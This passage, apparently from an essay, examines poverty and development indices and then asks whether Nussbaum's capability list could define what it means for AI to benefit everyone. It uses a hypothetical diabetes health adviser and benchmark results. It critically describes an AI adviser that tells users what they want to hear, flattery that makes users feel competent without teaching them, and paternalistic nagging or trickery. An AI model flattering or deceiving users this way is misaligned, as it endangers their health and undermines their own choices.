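Because of the MPI's cutoff, people can also choose to live without some of the things it measures and not be counted as poor. An Amish family that refused mains electricity and cooked on a wood stove would score only 2/18, and would need several more deprivations to be classified as poor.

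Measuring deprivation by household is a bigger problem. If a husband has completed six years of school and his wife has never attended, the household is not counted as deprived in years of schooling. Under Nussbaum's list, the wife would be counted separately.

Averages can also hide women's disadvantages. UNDP's Gender Development Index compares women's HDI with men's, and a score of 1 means parity. Ecuador scored 0.998 in 2023, although women there earned an estimated $12,333 a year and men $15,649. In the index, women's longer schooling and slightly better health score offset their lower income. UNDP also publishes a version of the HDI that adjusts for inequality, though governments seldom promote their scores on it. The adjustment lowers Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437.

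The HDI and the MPI cover life, health and basic education, along with some of the material conditions for the other capabilities on Nussbaum's list, but neither covers most of the list. A woman whose husband beats her and who may not vote, work or change her religion could live in a household with no deprivations under the MPI, in a country with a very high HDI. A government can therefore accept both indices while rejecting the disputed parts of the list.

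### The Human Freedom Index

UNDP once tried to measure some of those parts. Its 1991 report included a Human Freedom Index, which scored 88 countries out of 40. The index used judgements from Charles Humana's *World Human Rights Guide* on each of 40 freedoms. These freedoms included freedom of religion, peaceful assembly and equality of the sexes in marriage, as well as homosexuality between consenting adults and deciding how many children to have. Sweden and Denmark scored highest, with 38. The United States scored 33, India 14, China 2 and Iraq 0.

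The reaction was hostile. *U.N. Report Links World Poverty to Lack of Freedom* (Gacek, 1991), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, cites a *New York Times* article headlined "U.N. Index on Freedom Enrages Third World".

In 1992 UNDP replaced the index with a Political Freedom Index, for which experts scored countries on five freedoms. This time it published scores only for groups of countries. *U.N. Report Backtracks on Link Between Freedom and Development* (Cowin, 1992), also written for the Heritage Foundation, reports an average of 83.7 for countries with high human development and 42.8 for those with low. Governments had little reason to be angry, because the table didn't show their individual scores. UNDP then dropped this index as well.

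*Using indicators for human rights accountability* (2000), a chapter of a later UNDP report, attributes the decision to the indices' methods. Both relied on people's judgements without including the evidence behind them, so a government that scored four out of ten could not tell why it hadn't scored five, or what to change.

These are good reasons. Humana's marks also described the world of 1985, and 18 countries had moved towards greater freedom by 1991. But the first HDI had serious faults too, and UNDP kept it and improved it. UNDP also still considered freedom important. *Political freedom and human development* (1992), a chapter of UNDP's report for that year, says that if people aren't free to make choices, the whole process of widening those choices "becomes a mockery". The governments' anger probably contributed to the index's disappearance.

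These governments had money at stake, so their anger doesn't show that they, let alone their citizens, thought freedom was a Western value. Gacek complained that UNDP planned to give Cuba $10.9 million over five years and Poland, which was much freer, only $3.5 million. The following year Cowin wanted the United States, UNDP's largest donor, to withhold its contribution unless UNDP changed its approach. A finance minister in a poor country could believe in free speech and still not want a published score that others might use to cut his budget.

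Even people who liked the index disagreed with some of it. Gacek thought that a country shouldn't lose marks for executing murderers and that the index should have given more attention to economic freedom. Even Americans who agreed that freedom matters disagreed about which freedoms to list.

### National poverty measures

Many countries now have an MPI of their own, using the same method with indicators they have chosen. These national MPIs are a practical test of local realization, because each government has to decide what poverty means in its own country:

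- Mexico adopted an official multidimensional measure in 2009. It combines income with six social rights, including social security and access to food.
- Colombia's, from 2011, includes long-term unemployment, informal work and care for young children.
- El Salvador consulted people living in poverty. Its measure includes crime, restrictions on daily life because of insecurity, and a lack of public places for recreation.
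- Chile added a dimension for social networks and cohesion, which covers unequal treatment as well as having someone to turn to for help.
- India kept close to the global MPI but added care during pregnancy and having a bank account.

Nearly all national multidimensional poverty indices include health, education and living conditions. This is decent evidence of agreement on those three headings, but weaker than if the countries had chosen them independently, because many countries started from the same model and had advice from Alkire's research centre in Oxford.

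El Salvador's additions partly cover bodily integrity and play from Nussbaum's list, and Chile's partly cover affiliation. Salvadorans knew without reading Nussbaum that people suffer when gangs keep them indoors. Her list looks less foreign when people living in poverty raise some of the same concerns.

Local realization lets a country decide what form play should take, but not whether to include it. India's measure has no item for recreation, and national MPIs very rarely include political freedom. The variety among national MPIs therefore can't confirm that countries are all realizing one list in different ways, since they may have different lists with some items in common. India's omission doesn't prove that it rejects play as an entitlement, because a poverty measure has a narrower purpose than a constitution.

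Countries can also respond to local needs without changing the list. Alkire and Selden compare two districts of Lesotho, Butha-Buthe and Mohale's Hoek, whose MPI values are nearly the same (0.120 and 0.124). Undernutrition contributes much more to poverty in Butha-Buthe, and lack of schooling much more in Mohale's Hoek. Comparing the districts' needs in this way requires a shared set of indicators.

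### Gross National Happiness

Bhutan, a Buddhist kingdom, has gone furthest in developing its own measure. Its fourth king said in the 1970s that Gross National Happiness mattered more than gross national product, and the 2008 constitution directs the state to promote the conditions for pursuing Gross National Happiness.

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index has nine equally weighted domains: psychological wellbeing, health, education, time use, culture, governance, community, ecology and living standards. Researchers ask people about 33 indicators and count them as happy if they have enough in indicators that make up about two thirds of the total weight. Feeling cheerful is only a small part of the index, despite its name. Alkire helped design the index, which uses the Alkire-Foster method to count what people have enough of.

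Gross National Happiness covers much more of Nussbaum's list than the HDI does. Its governance domain includes political participation and people's sense of their rights, and its time-use domain includes sleep. Bhutan, a Buddhist monarchy, arrived at concerns close to affiliation, other species and control over one's environment through its own tradition, which is how Nussbaum hopes agreement will come about. Alkire's part in the index makes this agreement somewhat less independent, although the king's idea came decades earlier.

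Some of the indicators would trouble Nussbaum. The survey measures how often people pray and meditate, so it treats religious practice as good for them and not just as a liberty. The index as a whole is more tolerant than these individual questions, because nobody needs to do well on all 33 indicators to count as happy. An atheist can still qualify by doing well on others.

The culture domain also includes questions about *driglam namzha*, the traditional code of dress and conduct. In 1989 the government began to require the code in public, and at about the same time it removed Nepali from the schools. Over the next few years, around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were forced out, and most ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. The survey covers only people who live in Bhutan, so it excludes those who left. For the Nepali speakers, the local realization of cultural life was the majority's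 culture, and a right not to practice it would have mattered a great deal.

### Why governments use the indices

UNDP can calculate a country's HDI without its government's consent, because the figures come from bodies such as the UN Population Division, UNESCO and the World Bank. Hsu and colleagues explain that UNDP tells national statistical offices in advance where its numbers come from, and that an office that disputes a figure must take it up with the organisation that supplied it. A country's place in the HDI table is therefore not evidence of what its government values.

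The MPI relies on household surveys, which need government permission and funding. For decades the United States was the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys, one of the largest sources, until it ended its support in 2025. The data that poor countries have about themselves partly reflect what donors wanted to know. That could explain some of the agreement on health and education, since these were the statistics available.

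We learn more from what governments do with the results. In December 2026, Shen's *China enters very high human development group* (2026) reported in the state-run *Global Times* that China had become the first country to climb from the low human development group to the very high one, with an HDI of 0.813. A People's Daily commentary on what the score means, *中国人类发展指数升至0.813，意味着什么* (2026), celebrated the result and then argued that no single model of modernisation suits every country.

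A government can consistently agree that everyone should live long and go to school while denying that there is only one way to achieve these goals. But China can also use this argument to treat competitive elections as part of somebody else's model. Nussbaum considers political liberty an entitlement in itself, not an optional way of providing other entitlements. An index that doesn't measure political liberty can't help settle whether China or Nussbaum is right.

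Democracies misuse the ranking too. In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Ontario was discriminating by funding Roman Catholic schools but not those of other religions. According to *Using indicators for human rights accountability*, the province refused to offer a remedy, and its premier pointed out that Canada was top of the HDI. He assumed that the ranking reflected how the country treated religious minorities, which the HDI does not measure.

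Aid gives poorer governments another reason to take part. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals call for halving poverty "in all its forms and dimensions" by 2030, and Alkire and Selden encourage the least developed countries to report their MPI to show progress. A ministry that wants donors to notice its work might report an MPI regardless of its view of capabilities. In its 2000 chapter, UNDP warned that tying indicators to trade or aid would give governments new incentives to manipulate their reports.

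A national MPI that a government adopts for use at home is better evidence of agreement, because its results can embarrass the government. When Mexico and Colombia made theirs official, they gave journalists and opposition parties a regular occasion to ask why people still lacked social security or decent work. Governments don't usually invite such questions unless they, or enough of their voters, think these things matter.

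UN member states have since asked for something broader. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, they called for an expert group to recommend a small number of "country-owned and universally applicable" indicators to complement gross domestic product. The group's recommendations, which were due in 2026, aren't binding, so they will be evidence of agreement only where governments adopt them. Life expectancy easily meets both criteria because every country measures it and wants to raise it, but free speech may not, because a government that owns its indicators can decide to leave it out.

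## Could a capability list define what it means for AI to benefit everyone?

People who think gross domestic product is too narrow a measure of progress have a similar complaint about artificial intelligence (AI). Developers often promise that AI will benefit everyone, but they seldom explain what counts as a benefit. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) cites a 2019 review in which roughly half of the guidelines for ethical AI didn't mention benefit.

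Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that economic output will become a less reliable measure of how much people benefit if AI can do most intellectual work. The price of a digital service may fall almost to zero even if it helps people enormously, and wages will no longer spread the gains if machines do most of the work. Output could also grow while people lose their health, their trust in each other or control over their own lives.

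User preferences are the other obvious measure of benefit, and developers already train language models on people's judgements about which answers are better. But Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, point out that people may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. Ruan adds that an AI system can satisfy wants that it helped to create. Sen and Nussbaum worried that deprived people learn to want less. AI users may instead learn to want what a product offers, but in both cases satisfied preferences are poor evidence that people have benefited.

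Asking what people are able to be and do avoids both problems, at least in principle. Writers who want to apply this idea to AI disagree about whether they need a list of capabilities.

### From consensus to capabilities

The idea of basing AI's values on an overlapping consensus goes back to the philosopher Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel argued that developers need to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, not the true morality, and he suggested that human rights might provide some. He used neither Nussbaum's list nor Sen's public reasoning. His suggestion faces the same dilemma over who counts as "reasonable", and agreeing on rights doesn't settle whether people can use them.

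London and Heidari tried to close that gap with a formal model, which starts from Sen's notation. A person has resources (x), personal characteristics such as eyesight and literacy (c), and social conditions such as roads and customs (s). If she uses her resources in a certain way (f), she achieves a particular combination of functionings:

b = f(x; s, c)

Her freedom, Q, contains every combination she could achieve. London and Heidari then use Nussbaum's ten central capabilities to set a minimum. They score each way of living on all ten (r) and compare the scores with a threshold for each (θ). Her "real freedom" contains only the ways of living that reach every threshold at once:

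Q* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ}

In an invented example, there are only two capabilities, health and affiliation, each with a threshold of 5. A woman with a chronic illness can live near her clinic, where she scores 8 for health and 2 for affiliation, or near her family, where she scores 3 for health and 7 for affiliation. She falls below one threshold in either place, so she has no acceptable option and Q* is empty. If an AI system helped her manage her illness while she lived near her family, she might score 6 for each and have one acceptable option.

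London and Heidari call a benefit meaningful if it improves Q* or improves the best lives open to someone by her own considered values. A smart speaker that saves people from reaching for their phones usually does neither. They also say that an AI system must not empty Q*, and must not remove one of a person's best options unless she still has something she values at least as much.

Read literally, London and Heidari's definition of improving Q* leaves out the woman in the example, because it requires a new option to be better than one already in Q*, and she had none. They clearly mean to include her, since they say that lifting someone over a threshold is the most significant kind of benefit. A small change to the definition would include her.

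They also depart from Nussbaum on thresholds, which she lets each nation set for itself, within limits. Their model uses the same thresholds in every society and varies them only with a person's characteristics, because some disabilities are so severe that nobody could bring the person up to the usual level.

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) use Nussbaum's list to audit AI systems. They ask which conversion factors the developers assumed users have. Their example is a widely used American algorithm that estimated patients' health risks from what their care had cost. This worked only for people who could get care, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than white patients who were equally sick.

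In the audit, developers document how they built the system, and software flags the passages that bear on conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists then discuss the results with the developers, who may change the design. This is more practical than telling engineers to respect autonomy, but it depends on the company wanting to know what the audit finds.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025*, which is about AI, is closer to Sen. It describes the goal of development as people living "lives that they value and have reasons to value". In the foreword to the report's overview, *A matter of choice* (2025), Achim Steiner, then head of UNDP, argues that AI's impact will depend on how people choose to design and use it.

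UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered 21 countries with 63% of the world's population. About 20% of respondents already used AI. In countries below the "very high" HDI group, about two thirds expected to use it in education, health and work. Euronews (2025) reports that 60% expected AI to affect their employment positively. These answers show that people outside rich countries also have hopes for AI. But expecting to use AI is different from benefiting from it, and a survey is not public reasoning in Sen's sense, because respondents don't hear each other's reasons.

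Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, cite both Sen and Nussbaum but adopt neither Nussbaum's list nor Sen's procedure. They want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and want users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them. But they suggest that developers could start from values that recur across many cultures, such as safety, relationships and the ability to exercise agency. These look a lot like bodily integrity, affiliation and practical reason on Nussbaum's list. It seems hard to support flourishing in general without at least a short list.

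Ruan (August 2026) defines value as a contribution to people's durable capabilities, and holds that gains elsewhere cannot make up for a fall below a critical threshold. This structure is close to Nussbaum's, but Ruan leaves open which dimensions count and who decides.

### One health adviser in two countries

Suppose a company offers the same AI health adviser in two countries, and two Muslim women with diabetes ask it whether they can fast during Ramadan. Both take medicine that can lower their blood sugar dangerously if they fast. Leila lives in a city, wears a glucose monitor and can see a doctor this week. Zainab lives in a village six hours from the nearest clinic and has no way to test her blood sugar. She shares a phone with her husband, and her mother-in-law decides what the household eats.

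The company could design the adviser with any of three aims:

| Aim | Advice to Leila | Advice to Zainab |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Fasting will be fine, since that is what she hopes to hear | The same, with no questions about her constant tiredness, which she no longer thinks of as illness |
| Healthy behaviour | Don't fast, with repeated warnings until she agrees | Don't fast, and eat foods that she doesn't choose or buy |
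| The capability for health | The risks, how to prepare with her doctor, and that the choice is hers | Warning signs she can notice without a monitor, where she could get care, and questions about whether she could safely stop fasting |

Aiming at satisfaction could put both women in hospital. Aiming at healthy behaviour would probably protect Leila's blood sugar, but it would count her as a failure if she understood the risks and fasted anyway. It could also lead the company to neglect Zainab, because if the adviser were judged by its users' average blood sugar, the company would get better results by concentrating on people like Leila, who are easier to help.

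Ratti and Graves use the health researcher Jennifer Prah Ruger's distinction between health functioning, which is how healthy someone is, and health agency, which is their ability to pursue the health goals they value. An adviser that aimed at capability would try to increase Leila's health agency and accept her decision.

London and Heidari allow paternalism only under strict conditions. A friend may pull you off the wrong train if he knows where you want to go, you haven't noticed the mistake, there is no time to tell you, and he does no disproportionate harm. An AI adviser that is already talking to Leila can tell her the risks, so it would hardly ever be justified in tricking her. It could send her stern reminders if she had asked for them.

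Zainab's case is harder, because telling her the choice is hers doesn't make it so. The adviser could mention that Islamic law exempts people whom fasting would harm, which might persuade her mother-in-law more than a medical argument would. But the adviser can't supply a clinic or protect her if her family punishes her for eating.

Much of what the adviser needs to know about each country is factual, such as where the clinics are and what food costs, and it can look this up or ask. How much care each woman should be able to get is harder to specify. Suppose Leila's government guarantees glucose monitors and Zainab's guarantees one visit a year from a nurse. On London and Heidari's model, the same minimum applies to both women, so Zainab's country may be failing her. On Nussbaum's view, her country has some freedom to set a lower threshold.

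Now suppose both women ask about ending a pregnancy, which is legal in Leila's country and a crime in Zainab's. Nussbaum's list includes choice in matters of reproduction but doesn't settle this question. If the company follows local law, Zainab gets less help. If it gives both women the same answer, it imposes its own reading of the list on a country that has chosen another. The company couldn't decide between these options by collecting more local data.

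### Can anyone observe a capability?

The company can record what Leila and Zainab do, but not what they could have done. If both women fast, their records look the same, although only one had a choice. Ratti and Graves would look at the conversion factors instead. Nobody can see Zainab's capability for health directly, but an auditor can check whether the adviser assumes she has a glucose monitor.

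*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, October 2026) turned this approach into a test. It uses Sen's conversion factors but no list of capabilities. Its 400 messages, based on reports by the UN and human rights organisations, are from fictional people whose circumstances limit what they can do. The messages only hint at these limits. In one, an Afghan girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning.

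Iranmanesh and colleagues sent the messages to 15 AI models and had one of them, Gemini-3.5-Flash, score all the replies, including its own, from 1 to 5. On a sample, its scores agreed closely with those of people from the relevant regions. All 15 models received lower scores, by 24% on average, for whether the person could act on the advice than for whether the reply recognised their situation. When a child in debt bondage at a Pakistani brick kiln asked for help, models suggested that he communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness.

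For the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, the gap was only 5% (4.41 for recognising the situation and 4.17 for usable advice), so this weakness seems to shrink as models improve. Safety has improved less, and no model averaged more than 3.1 out of 5 on it. The score that matters most for someone like Zainab is for avoiding punishment by the user's family, employer or community, and GPT-6.1-Sol scored only 2.68 there.

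The scenarios seem realistic. People from 37 countries checked 200 of them and recognised the situation in 189. But all the messages are in English, and the test scores a single reply, whereas a good adviser would ask Zainab some questions first. The test also scores only the advice, so it can show that a model assumes options people don't have, but not that anyone who followed better advice became freer.

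### Who gave the developer a mandate?

Nussbaum leaves the details of her list to citizens, legislatures and courts. A company that writes a threshold into its software makes a similar decision for millions of people who can't vote it out.

One reply is to ask the public. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project by the company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, that asked about a thousand people to help draft principles for a language model. The resulting model showed less social bias and did just as well on standard tests. This is probably the nearest AI developers have come to Sen's public reasoning, but the participants were all Americans. OpenAI later surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed some of its rules to match their views, but it rejected other proposals as too risky. It may have been right to do so, but it still made the final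 decision, as Nussbaum did when she chose which of her critics' points should change her list.

Another reply is to let communities adapt general-purpose models to their own values. This would reduce the power of a few companies, but Zainab's community includes her mother-in-law, and if village leaders could remove advice about contraception, the adviser might fit local values better but would be less useful to Zainab. Laukkonen and colleagues ask whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing, and leave the question open. Governments aren't always a safer choice. Chinese law requires generative AI to follow the Communist Party's "core socialist values", whereas Nussbaum meant the latitude in her approach to apply to democracies.

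Nussbaum's list is better suited to testing AI than to serving as its goal, because testing takes much less authority. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, separates judging AI by an outside standard from building ethical commitments into its design. His example of an outside standard is a 2019 UN roadmap that assessed AI by existing development goals and human rights. Anyone can use Nussbaum's list in the same way to point out that an adviser leaves women like Zainab worse off, just as anyone can use it to criticise a government. But deciding how much health care Zainab should get, and designing a product around the answer, requires a mandate that no developer has.

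### When capabilities conflict

Even as a test, the list can give unclear results. Suppose Zainab wants to delay another pregnancy, and the adviser sends her reminders about contraception. They protect her health, but her husband might read them on the shared phone and beat her. Bodily health and bodily integrity are both on the list, and Nussbaum doesn't let a gain in one make up for a loss in the other.

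Ratti and Graves avoid such conflicts by considering only health, to keep their example simple. London and Heidari's model does better when Zainab has at least one acceptable option, because the adviser must not take that option away. If she has none, they ask only that the adviser not reduce her access to basic capabilities. That is little help if sending the reminders endangers her and not sending them leaves her with a pregnancy she wants to avoid.

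Nussbaum gives the best reply, which is to look for a way to remove the conflict. The adviser could ask whether the phone is private before sending anything, and offer to leave no record. A good designer would probably think of this only after imagining a user like Zainab, which supports the kind of audit Ratti and Graves propose.

Conflicts between people are harder. The company may have to choose between adding features for Leila and making the adviser work offline for Zainab. London and Heidari say that their model doesn't rank different people's claims, and they warn that a product could help many people who are already privileged. Their model can therefore define a benefit to one person, but not what it means to benefit everyone. Nussbaum's thresholds give a partial answer, since they put Zainab's clinic before Leila's convenience, but they don't help the company choose between two people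 who are both below the threshold.

### Help that people come to depend on

A good AI adviser could also give people more options while making them worse at choosing. London and Heidari observe that once people rely on an AI system for something important, any fault in it can do them serious harm. Practical reason is at risk too, because someone who asks the adviser about every decision may lose the habit of judging for herself.

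Dependence isn't always a loss. If Leila lets the adviser count the carbohydrates in her meals, she does less arithmetic and may have more time to think about how she wants to live. Nussbaum even allows people to use their practical reason to put themselves under a religious authority, so she could hardly object if Leila chose to follow an AI adviser. But Leila should still be able to stop using it. If the company doubled the adviser's price, she would need to know enough to manage her diabetes without it, or have a doctor who could help.

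Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to find out whether an AI system acts as a scaffold or a crutch. A scaffold helps someone complete a task and builds the skills she needs to do it alone. With a scaffold, Zainab would learn to recognise low blood sugar herself, which would still help her when her husband had the phone.

Showing that an adviser works this way would require long-term studies of people, and most current tests of flourishing score answers to single questions. Until such studies exist, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest watching for short-term changes in how autonomous and competent users feel. These changes would be easy to measure, but an adviser that flattered Leila could make her feel more competent without teaching her anything about her diabetes.
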